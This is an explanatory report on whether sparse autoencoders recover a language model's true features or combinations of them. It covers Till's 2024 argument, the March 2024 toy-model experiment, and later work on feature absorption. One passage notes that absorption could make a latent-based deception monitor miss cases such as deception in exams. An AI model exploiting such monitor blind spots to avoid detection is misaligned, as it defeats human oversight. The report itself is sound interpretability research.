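# Do sparse autoencoders learn true features or combinations of them? The March 2024 toy-model experiment and its aftermath

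## Why might a sparse autoencoder learn combinations of features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Researchers hope to use it to break the larger model's internal state into parts that a person can name, such as a part that responds to Arabic script. They disagree about whether the parts an SAE finds are the ones the model uses. In February 2024 Demian Till argued that the way researchers train SAEs pushes them towards common combinations of features, at the expense of the individual features.

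### Features, superposition and the autoencoder

When a language model reads a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which form a vector in a 512-dimensional space. Most work on SAEs starts from the hypothesis that a network represents features, meaning properties of its input, as directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this hypothesis at length. If two features are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, the activation vector is $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the features' directions.

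A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use this extra room by training one to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap, is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

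Superposition would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied at the AI company Anthropic, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also suggests a way out: look for a large set of directions such that a handful of them, added together, rebuild each activation vector. Their SAE does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

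$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent. Each latent has one column of $W_d$, its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which assumes an answer to the question this report asks. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons.

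Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activation sizes multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Researchers really want to minimize L0, the average number of latents active on an input, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty instead.

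If the penalty counts only the activations and nothing fixes the length of the decoder directions, training could make every direction ten times longer and every activation ten times smaller, cutting the penalty by nine tenths without changing the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) normalises its dictionary vectors to prevent this, and Bricken and colleagues also hold each decoder direction to length 1. Some later SAEs instead multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction when computing the penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two versions have the same optimal solutions up to scaling, so what follows applies to both.

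### The hope of 2023, and how one would check it

Cunningham and colleagues supposed that every activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" vectors belonging to the network, and they wanted a dictionary with a close match for each of those vectors. Recovery means a one-to-one match between latents and true features. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data.

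Cunningham and colleagues had some reason for optimism. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already tried the method on artificial data built from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. They made some features more frequent than others and gave them random correlations. The SAE's decoder directions closely matched the true ones over nearly a tenfold range of L1 coefficients, and they still matched when the dictionary had several times more latents than there were features. The researchers had half expected the SAE to reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. Cunningham and colleagues could also point to a mathematical proof that L1 minimisation can recover the vectors behind sparse data.

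The language-model results then looked good as well. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens of Anthropic's small model but 81% of the tokens that activated one latent. Removing that latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues still declined to say whether models are "in some fundamental sense" composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

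The Conjecture researchers also found, using artificial data, that an SAE with too small an L1 coefficient can reconstruct its data well but recover the features badly. To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between each true feature and its closest latent, then averaged the results. This score ignores latents that aren't the closest match for any feature, so a dictionary could contain every true feature plus many combinations and still score perfectly. The distinction between reconstruction and recovery has since become standard. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery as an endpoint separate from the reconstruction and sparsity that the training objective rewards. Recovery can't be measured directly in a language model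 because there is no list of true features to check against.

### Till's argument

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, gave a working definition of a true feature as a direction in a model's activation space that encodes one reasonably distinct quantity, such as the model's confidence that some concept is present. A true feature also has a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the model's output in an understandable way. Finally, it is atomic, meaning that an arbitrary sum of two true features need not be a true feature, even if it passes the other two tests. The argument depends on this last condition. A direction for "the word 'the' in mathematical prose" may be interpretable and have predictable effects, but it is not a true feature if the model builds it out of "the" and "mathematics".

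His example has three true features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could use one latent for each feature, which is what researchers want. Or it could use one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for the two together, leaving no latent for feature 3.

A short calculation supports the case Till made in words and diagrams. Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both active at size 1. Two separate latents rebuild the activation vector with activations of 1 and 1, so the L1 penalty applies to a total activation of 2. The vector itself, $d_1 + d_2$, has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single latent whose decoder direction points along it needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is 29% lower.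 Combining three such features would reduce the total from 3 to about 1.73. No set of unit-length directions can rebuild a vector exactly with a total activation smaller than the vector's length, and a single latent pointing along the vector reaches that minimum.

The combined latent lowers the loss by about $0.59\lambda$ each time the common pair appears, but leaving out feature 3 raises the loss whenever that feature appears. If feature 3 is also perpendicular to the others and appears at size 1, omitting it adds a squared error of 1 and removes a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, a net increase of $1 - \lambda$. Ignoring the slight shrinkage of activations that an L1 penalty causes, the dictionary without feature 3 has the lower loss once the pair is about fifteen times as common as feature 3 with $\lambda = 0.1$, or about 170 times as common with $\lambda = 0.01$. Frequencies in language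 easily differ by that much, so the incentive isn't limited to extreme settings.

As a commenter under the post pointed out, the saving only appears if the single-feature latents are inactive when both features are present, and the pair's latent is inactive when only one is. One layer of encoder weights can meet both conditions if each feature is either absent or exactly at size 1. Write $x$ and $y$ for the sizes of features 1 and 2. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ is active only for feature 1 alone, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ only for feature 2 alone, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ only for both. If the sizes vary, latents can activate in the wrong cases. For example, feature 1 alone at size 2 would activate the pair's latent.

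Till considered and rejected two simple fixes, adding latents and lowering $\lambda$. A fourth latent would make room for feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always kept the same proportions, but if the proportions vary, the SAE may use the extra latents for more mixtures of that common pair. Even in an SAE wide enough to represent everything, the true features would be hard to find among combinations with nearly the same meaning. Lowering $\lambda$ weakens the incentive to combine features, but it also weakens the pressure towards sparsity that was meant to separate them. Till doubted that any value would prevent the combinations and still separate the features. This is speculative, and the Conjecture group's results on artificial data count somewhat against it because a broad range of values worked there, though those data had no deliberately common pair of the kind he had in mind.

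### Two readings of feature splitting

Till thought the effect was already visible in Anthropic's results. Bricken and colleagues had trained SAEs of increasing width on the same model and found that one latent in a small SAE tends to correspond to several more specific latents in a larger one. They called this feature splitting. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose split into one for topology and abstract algebra, one for complex analysis, and others. The new latents had similar meanings, and their decoder directions were at small angles to one another.

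Anthropic's researchers conjectured that the fine distinctions exist in the model itself. On their account, an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of true features, many of them packed tightly together because they have similar effects on the output. A small SAE has too few latents to represent each one separately, so it returns a coarser summary. They noted that the split latents have different effects on the model's predictions. The latent for "the" in general mathematical text raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while the one for "the" in algebra and topology raises the probability of words like "quotient" and "subgroup".

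Till interpreted the same pattern as a product of the method. Suppose the model has separate, nearly perpendicular features for the token "the", for mathematical prose and for physics writing. "The" often occurs with one of the other two, so an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent for "the" plus mathematics and another for "the" plus physics. A wider SAE can use its extra latents for rarer combinations, such as "the" plus mathematics plus topology, so its latents become more specific even though the model has not changed.

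The geometry is consistent with both accounts. Two equal-weight combinations that share one of their two components have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and two that share two of three have 0.67, so Till's account also predicts clusters that tighten as splitting proceeds. The differing predictions are consistent with both accounts too. In Anthropic's one-layer model, a direction's effect on the output is close to linear, so the sum of a "the" direction and a topology direction should also favour topological nouns. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues called "cat" and "car" features and "cat+car" a mixture, which matches Till's intuition. But their working definition of a feature was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and a large enough network might well dedicate one to "the" in topology.

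Dorrell's analysis undercuts one part of Anthropic's conjecture, that unlimited width would reveal the model's own set of features. He studies the same loss with an ideal encoder. If two latents with different directions are active on one data point, a third latent aimed straight at that point can replace them with a lower sparsity penalty, as in the earlier drop from 2 to 1.41. Given enough latents, splitting continues until each separate direction in the data has its own latent. Where the splitting stops depends on the data and on $\lambda$, and nothing indicates when it has gone past the features the model uses. This does not show that any particular split in Anthropic's SAEs was spurious.

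### Does it matter, and what to do about it

A commenter under Till's post had made a similar point about the limit. With infinite width and data, an SAE could reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data, so those two quantities are only proxies for what researchers want. The commenter thought they might still be useful at practical sizes. The commenter also argued that too much splitting is better than too little, because researchers can still trace a model's computations when some features are split into several pieces, whereas a latent that combines unrelated things recreates the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

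Till doubted that a one-layer encoder could keep all those neighbouring latents inactive, but mostly agreed. He still worried that a rare feature might get no latent, not even as part of a combination, and so could not be recovered by recombining latents. Learning combinations could also make monitoring less reliable. If a model has a feature for deception and an SAE gives "deception in exams" its own latent, the general deception latent may not activate in exams, and anyone using it to detect deception will miss those cases. Researchers later documented a closely related problem in language models and named it feature absorption.

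Till proposed adding a third term to the loss to penalise decoder directions that aren't perpendicular. In its simplest form, the term is the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between every pair of decoder directions. It would penalise the overlap between a latent for "the" plus mathematics and one for "the" plus physics, but would be almost zero for separate latents for "the", mathematics and physics. He applied the penalty to the decoder because the encoder's weights also have to compensate for interference, so they indicate a feature's direction less reliably. Comparing every pair becomes compute-intensive because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

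The proposal assumes that true features are close to perpendicular, though under superposition they can't all be exactly perpendicular. If Anthropic's account is right and models pack related features at small angles, the penalty would force apart directions that belong together. Till saw this problem and suggested penalising close alignment severely and slight overlap hardly at all. He also proposed checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and one for mathematical prose. If such sums held across many groups of latents, he thought, it would be reasonable to call splitting an artefact. It is easier to test whether an SAE responds to the incentive to combine features when the true features are known, and within a month Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) had built such a test case in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features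 in small toy models*.

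## What did the March 2024 experiment find, and was it a failure of the autoencoder?

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, published on 14 March 2024, reports that SAEs trained on a model with four true features learned combinations of them at almost every training setting tested. Several readers doubted that this was a failure of the SAEs, and Evan Anders, the lead author, came to agree with them about part of the data.

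Anders was a postdoctoral researcher at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics who had previously worked on astrophysical fluid dynamics. Jessica Howard held a fellowship there. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier is co-director of Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and a research fellowship, according to Mentoring Club's *Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier*. Two posts by Clement Neo appear on *Apart Research*, an Alignment Forum page by Kran, habryka and Hoelscher-Obermaier that collects writing by and about Apart's researchers. The post on composed features lists no Apart affiliation.

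### Two sets of two features

The data follow an example from Chris Olah of Anthropic, in which every input is a coloured shape, such as a green circle or a red triangle. Anders and his co-authors reduced this to two sets of two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the other. Every input contains exactly one $x$ and one $y$, and each of the four possible pairs appears with probability 0.25.

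Features within a set therefore exclude each other, but features from different sets occur independently. If $x_1$ is present, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are still equally likely. Each feature's amplitude (its size when present) is a random number between 0 and 1. In one condition, the two amplitudes in an input are always identical, which is the only correlation between the two sets. In the other, the amplitudes are independent.

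This makes the experiment narrower than Till's argument. In his example, a common pair of features crowded out a rare one, whereas here all four features are equally common, and so are all four pairs. The experiment tests whether an SAE can separate features that always occur in pairs.

The model that stores these features is the small network Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. It squeezes the four inputs into two hidden dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

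$$h = Wx$$

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

After training, the model stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ as opposite directions, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as another opposite pair at right angles to the first. This works because the two members of a set never appear together. When $x_1$ is active, the output for $x_2$ is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error. The authors were surprised to see superposition, since each feature is present in half of the inputs and superposition normally needs features to be rare. But because the features in each set exclude each other, two signed numbers are enough to describe any input, one for each set, and the model has exactly two dimensions.

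A two-dimensional hidden layer also makes the results easy to draw. With $x_1$ at $(1, 0)$, $x_2$ at $(-1, 0)$, $y_1$ at $(0, 1)$ and $y_2$ at $(0, -1)$, a latent that matches a true feature has a decoder direction along one of the axes. A latent that combines an $x$ with a $y$ in equal parts points at 45 degrees to the axes.

### What the SAEs learned

The authors trained SAEs on the hidden vectors $h$, with decoder directions of length 1 and a loss of

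$$\frac{\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}{\|h\|_2^2} + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

averaged over the data. Dividing by $\|h\|_2^2$ means that an SAE that outputs zero always scores 1 on the reconstruction term. They tried five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 1, with 128 million training samples per SAE. The post does not list the number of latents among these settings, but its discussion of the learned directions implies four, one for each true feature.

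With identical amplitudes, most latents pointed away from the axes. Of the five SAEs shown, which differed only in their random start, just one found even a single true feature. Changing the learning rate or $\lambda$ didn't fix this. The researchers admitted that the case was contrived and that the pairs are probably a more natural description of these data than the features they had built in.

They expected independent amplitudes to make it easier for the SAE to find the true features, because the inputs are no longer fixed pairs scaled up and down. Instead, the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly than before at nearly every setting. According to the post's summary, SAEs find composed features "regardless of learning rate" or L1 coefficient, which slightly overstates the results in its body. At high learning rates and low $\lambda$, some runs did find true features. But other runs at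 the same settings reached a lower loss with composed latents, so a researcher who kept the run with the lowest loss would have kept a composed one.

An SAE arguably can't be expected to separate features that never appear separately in its training data, so the experiment also used data in which 50% or 75% of inputs contained only one feature. The published results are for the 75% version, in which each of the four features appears alone in 18.75% of inputs and each pair appears in 6.25%, with independent amplitudes. Some of the lowest-loss SAEs now contained true features, whereas none had before. Composed latents still appeared in many of them, with no clear pattern across learning rates or values of $\lambda$.

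### Why penalising overlap did not help

The authors also tested the remedy from *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, a loss term that penalises decoder directions for not being perpendicular. One version used the average cosine similarity between pairs of directions, and the other used the average absolute value of that similarity. Neither made the SAEs better at finding the true features.

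The version without absolute values returned the same diagonals. Two opposite pairs at right angles have cosine similarities of $-1$, $-1$, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and these don't change if they all rotate together by 45 degrees. The penalty is therefore the same for the true features and the composed ones.

When the penalty used absolute cosine similarities, some SAEs again learned the diagonals. In others, two latents collapsed onto the same direction and left part of the plane uncovered. If the remaining two latents lie at right angles to a collapsed latent, one on either side, its absolute cosine similarities with the other three are 1, 0 and 0, a total of 1. To become useful, it has to rotate to the opposite side of the plane, where the total would also be 1. Halfway to the nearest perpendicular latent, it is at 45, 45 and 135 degrees from the others, and the total is about 2.12. Rotating would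 therefore raise the penalty at first and then only return it to its starting value.

This is weak evidence against Till's proposal in general. The penalty targets composed latents that overlap because they share a component. In this model $y_1$ and $y_2$ are opposites, so $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_1 + y_2$ are perpendicular even though they share $x_1$, and the penalty has no overlap to act on. The authors said that the term might still help in other models and needed more tests.

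### Were the composed features wrong?

A commenter called Ali thought the SAEs had succeeded. The plane containing $x_2$ and $y_1$ has infinitely many sets of perpendicular axes, and the experimenters had picked one when they generated the data. The SAE receives only points in the plane. It had found four directions that describe those points well, and in Ali's view nothing in the training data indicated which axes the experimenters had picked.

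Anders granted that one could generate the same data from different axes, but he still thought that learning the wrong ones would be a problem in a language model, where the original features might be harder to recover. If an SAE has latents for "the" in context A, "the" in context B and "the" in context C, he did not know how to work backwards to a feature for "the", supposing there is one. He also accepted Ali's more encouraging point that these SAEs had captured all four features, only rotated, whereas Till had worried about features that an SAE fails to learn at all.

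Another commenter, Lawrence, replied that Ali's criticism did not go far enough, because the data do have a distinguished set of axes, the diagonal ones. With identical amplitudes, every point lies on a diagonal, so a latent pointing along it reduces the L1 penalty, as in Till's argument. But in this case the diagonal latent also gives a sparser description by any measure, since one latent is active instead of two.

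Anders agreed. He wrote that the real features of the identical-amplitude data were not the ones he had claimed, so "the SAE isn't really learning 'composed features'" there. He wished he had skipped that dataset and gone straight to independent amplitudes, where the result had surprised him. After a month of further work, he no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem. He had withdrawn part of his interpretation, but the SAEs did learn the directions that the post shows.

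### What the L1 penalty favours with independent amplitudes

Lawrence thought much the same explanation covered the independent-amplitude data. Those points fill a square evenly, and he said the principal directions of a square (the directions in which the data vary most) are its diagonals. That is wrong, because a uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction (1/3 if it runs from $-1$ to 1), so it has no principal directions for an SAE to find. The same is true of the identical-amplitude data, whose four diagonal arms are equally long and equally common.

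His conclusion still holds, for a different reason. The following calculation does not come from the post or its comments. It assumes an SAE with four latents that form two opposite pairs at right angles, and it assumes exact reconstruction, which leaves the L1 penalty as the only difference between one dictionary and another. Let the two amplitudes be $a$ and $b$, independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With latents on the true axes, the total activation is $a + b$, which averages 1. With latents on the diagonals, the total is

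$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b)$$

The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the expected total is $\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{3}$, or about 0.943.

The average sparsity penalty is about 6% lower on the diagonals than on the true axes, even though two latents are active either way. The diagonals give a lower penalty whenever the smaller amplitude is more than about 41% of the larger one, which is true of 59% of inputs. When both features have size 1, the penalty is 2 on the true axes and 1.41 on the diagonals. When one feature has size 1 and the other is close to 0, the penalty is about 1 on the true axes and 1.41 on the diagonals.

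I think this makes the independent-amplitude result the most damaging one for the L1 penalty. The SAE did not find a sparser description here, because L0 is the same for both dictionaries. Ali's defence is also too strong in this case. A point's position along one true axis is independent of its position along the other, but a point at the far end of one diagonal must be near zero on the other. The data therefore contain evidence of how the experimenters built them. A method that looked for independent coordinates could use that evidence, but the L1 penalty pulls the SAE away from those coordinates.

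### When the penalty favours the true features

The same calculation gives a different answer for the data with single features. A feature appearing alone costs 0.5 on average if a latent points along it, and $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, if two diagonal latents have to share it. If a share $p$ of inputs contains a single feature, the expected costs are

$$\text{true axes: } 1 - 0.5p$$

$$\text{diagonals: } 0.943 - 0.236p$$

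These are equal at $p \approx 0.22$. Above that, the true features are cheaper.

| Data | L1 cost on true axes | L1 cost on diagonals | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pairs, identical amplitudes | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly composed directions, many not exactly diagonal |
| Always pairs, independent amplitudes | 1.00 | 0.94 | Almost always the diagonals |
| Single features 75% of the time, independent amplitudes | 0.63 | 0.77 | True features more often, but not reliably |

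At $p = 0.75$, the L1 penalty is about 23% higher for the diagonals than for the true axes. The post attributes composed latents to this penalty and presents the 75% result as a sign of how persistent the effect is. But if the SAEs had four latents, the penalty favored the true features in that condition, and training failed to find them. If they had more than four, an SAE might lower its penalty by keeping some composed directions alongside the true ones.

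There is separate evidence that training went wrong. Till commented that many of the SAEs had missed the best solution to their training objective. With identical amplitudes, that solution is perfectly diagonal for any $\lambda$, yet very few of the settings came close to it. He had already argued that the objective differs from what researchers want, and this was an additional problem. He suspected that an SAE with so few parameters easily gets stuck in a local minimum (a solution that no small change improves).

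Anders had also been surprised by the missed diagonals and could not fully explain them. His preliminary results suggested that SAEs with larger dictionaries, which learn more features, got stuck less often. In the table, the incentive to learn the diagonals is about five times as large with identical amplitudes as with independent ones, but the SAEs learned them less cleanly, so the size of the incentive can't be the only factor.

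### Larger toy models had recovered their features

A commenter called Logan pointed out that Lee Sharkey and colleagues had run a similar experiment with many more features and dimensions, and that some settings had worked. In that 2022 experiment, described in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, SAEs recovered 512 features from 256 dimensions, although larger dictionaries needed a larger L1 penalty.

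Anders and his co-authors had predicted that larger sets of features would help. Two sets of $n$ features contain $2n$ features but $n^2$ pairs. With $n = 2$ there are four of each, so a dictionary just large enough for the features is also just large enough for the pairs. With $n = 10$ there are 20 features and 100 pairs, and each pair is ten times rarer than each feature. A dictionary of 20 latents can't give every pair its own latent. In data like Conjecture's, 512 features could form more than 130,000 pairs. The two-by-two case is about as favourable to composed latents as a toy model can be, so its results don't provide a good estimate of how common composed latents are in larger SAEs.

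The small experiment exposes a weakness in one of the checks that Conjecture proposed for real models, which was to train dictionaries of different sizes and see whether they agree. The reasoning was that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. In the independent-amplitude data, SAEs across almost the whole range of settings agreed on the diagonals, so agreement can mean that SAEs share a bias. When the Conjecture researchers applied the check to a small language model, the dictionaries were often quite different, so they could not tell whether they had found the model's features. In a later comment on the report, a co-author wrote that SAEs probably don't learn the features that matter most to how the network functions, and that the ones they do learn are probably too fine-grained.

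Anders welcomed the evidence from larger models but asked Logan about a case it might have missed, in which a few features almost always appear together and hardly ever with anything else. Such strongly correlated features could bring the problem back even in a large dictionary, and a recovery score averaged over all features would barely change. If one latent along the diagonal replaced two of Conjecture's 512 features, each of the two would score 0.71 instead of 1, and the average would fall by about 0.001. Logan agreed that testing this would require building such a pair into the data by hand and looking at the scores of those two features alone.

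## Do autoencoders trained on language models show the same problem?

Language naturally contains strongly correlated features. For example, every token that spells "short" starts with S, so a feature for the word never appears without the feature for its first letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that in SAEs trained on language models, the latent for a first letter fails to activate on some words that start with it. They called this feature absorption. They found it in a language model first and then reproduced it in a toy model. Their paper, later an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, does not cite the March 2024 experiment.

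### A test with known answers

Chanin and colleagues chose to study each token's first letter, a property they could look up. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, receives each token as a single unit rather than as separate letters, so it has to store spelling somewhere. The researchers prompted it with a few lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word with the answer missing. They recorded the activations at the new word's token.

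For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates tokens starting with that letter from the rest. The probe served as a reference for how clearly the activations reveal the letter. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In each SAE, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly closer to the probe's direction than the others.

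No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a latent activates on most of the right tokens and few of the wrong ones. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents rarely activated on wrong tokens but missed many right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed few right tokens but activated on many wrong ones. The comparison could be called unfair, since the probes learned from labelled examples and the SAEs did not. The researchers replied that it is reasonable to judge these latents as first-letter detectors because they look like first-letter detectors when a person inspects them.

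### Why a latent for S misses "short"

In one SAE from layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to track "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085, which activates on variants of the word such as "SHORT", is active instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

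The researchers then tested whether the model uses that contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell, relative to its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. But the model might identify the word from the rest of the latent's direction and compute the letter later. To test this, they removed the probe's component from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The latent then had no significant effect, which means the model had been relying on the S component.

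For this one word, the second ablation shows that the model's own output depends on the direction the SAE has split between two latents, which answers the kind of objection Ali raised about the toy model's axes.

### How often it happens

To count such cases, the researchers first collect a letter's main latents. They start with the best one and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Next, they look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly while every main latent is inactive, and run the ablation test on those. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate for a letter is then

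$$\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with that letter that the probe identifies}}$$

The absorption rate varied widely between letters and had no clear pattern across layers. It was higher in wider SAEs, which is a problem for the hope that a large enough SAE will eventually list a model's features. It was also higher in SAEs with a lower L0. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but it also produces the letter latents that activate on too many wrong words. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

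The measured rates are probably too low. The method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still activates weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to the position where it will answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect. The researchers think absorption continues in those layers but can't show it with this method.

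Another version of the test avoids the layer limit by measuring how much each latent contributes to the activation along the probe direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this version to families of concepts as well as letters. It counts a case as full absorption when the main latents are essentially off and the largest contributor supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. This version lacks the ablation evidence that the model uses the direction.

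Absorption has also been found outside spelling, which is an unusual task for a language model. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which now had its own latent. This is a single illustrative case, with no measure of how often such absorption occurs.

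### Absorption in a toy model

Chanin and colleagues suspected that absorption happens because one feature always accompanies another. In October 2024 they tested this with a toy model, following the example of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. The model had four true features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always at size 1. The SAE had four latents.

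When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The next version changed only feature 1, which was still present in 5% of inputs but now appeared only when feature 0 was also present, as "short" appears only with "starts with S". The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3, but it no longer separated the parent (feature 0) from the child (feature 1).

The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder now had a negative weight on the child, which switched the latent off whenever the child was present. The child's latent still activated in the right cases, but its decoder direction had become a mixture of parent and child. When both features were present, the SAE used one latent with an activation of 1.42, whereas an SAE that had learned the true features would have used two, each with an activation of 1.

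Chanin and colleagues later proved that the sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the child's latent has the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present at size 1, the parent's latent activates at $1 - \delta$ and the child's at 1, which gives the reconstruction

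$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the total activation falls from 2 to 1. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which the SAEs described earlier don't allow. Holding its length at 1 raises the child's activation to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total becomes

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, so the conclusion holds, but the reduction is 29% instead of 50%. The toy model's activation of 1.42 is almost exactly what the corrected formula predicts.

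The 29% reduction is the same as in Till's example, but here the autoencoder doesn't have to leave out a rare feature to achieve it. A child feature never appears without its parent, so two latents are enough, one for the parent alone and one for both together.

### Weaker correlations and other kinds of SAE

The parent's latent doesn't always switch off completely. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's size vary a little around 1, the SAE learned what they call partial absorption. With both features at size 1, the child's latent activated at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. The parent's latent fell to 0.12 when the parent's size was 0.9, and to zero when it was 0.75.

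These numbers fit together if the child's latent always supplies the parent's direction at about 0.78. The mixture has fixed proportions, so it can't follow changes in the parent's size, and the parent's own latent adds the difference only when that size exceeds 0.78. Someone reading the parent's latent would conclude that the parent was almost absent when it was at or near full strength.

Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. When 5% of the child's appearances were on its own, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 with both features present and at 1 with only the parent present. In the October experiments, quadrupling the L1 penalty switched the parent's latent off again in such a case.

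Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK SAE, which has no L1 term and instead keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch of inputs. It still showed clear absorption, because merging parent and child leaves room for another latent to be active. The wrong dictionary had no such advantage in L0 in the March 2024 data with independent amplitudes. With a parent and child, it does activate fewer latents, so a training method that minimised L0 directly would still favour it.

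### Combinations in larger SAEs

Absorption is not a direct test of what Anders and his co-authors reported, because the colours and shapes that inspired the March 2024 experiment don't imply each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test, and cites the March post among the predictions that its results support. In its example, with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might use six latents, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination.

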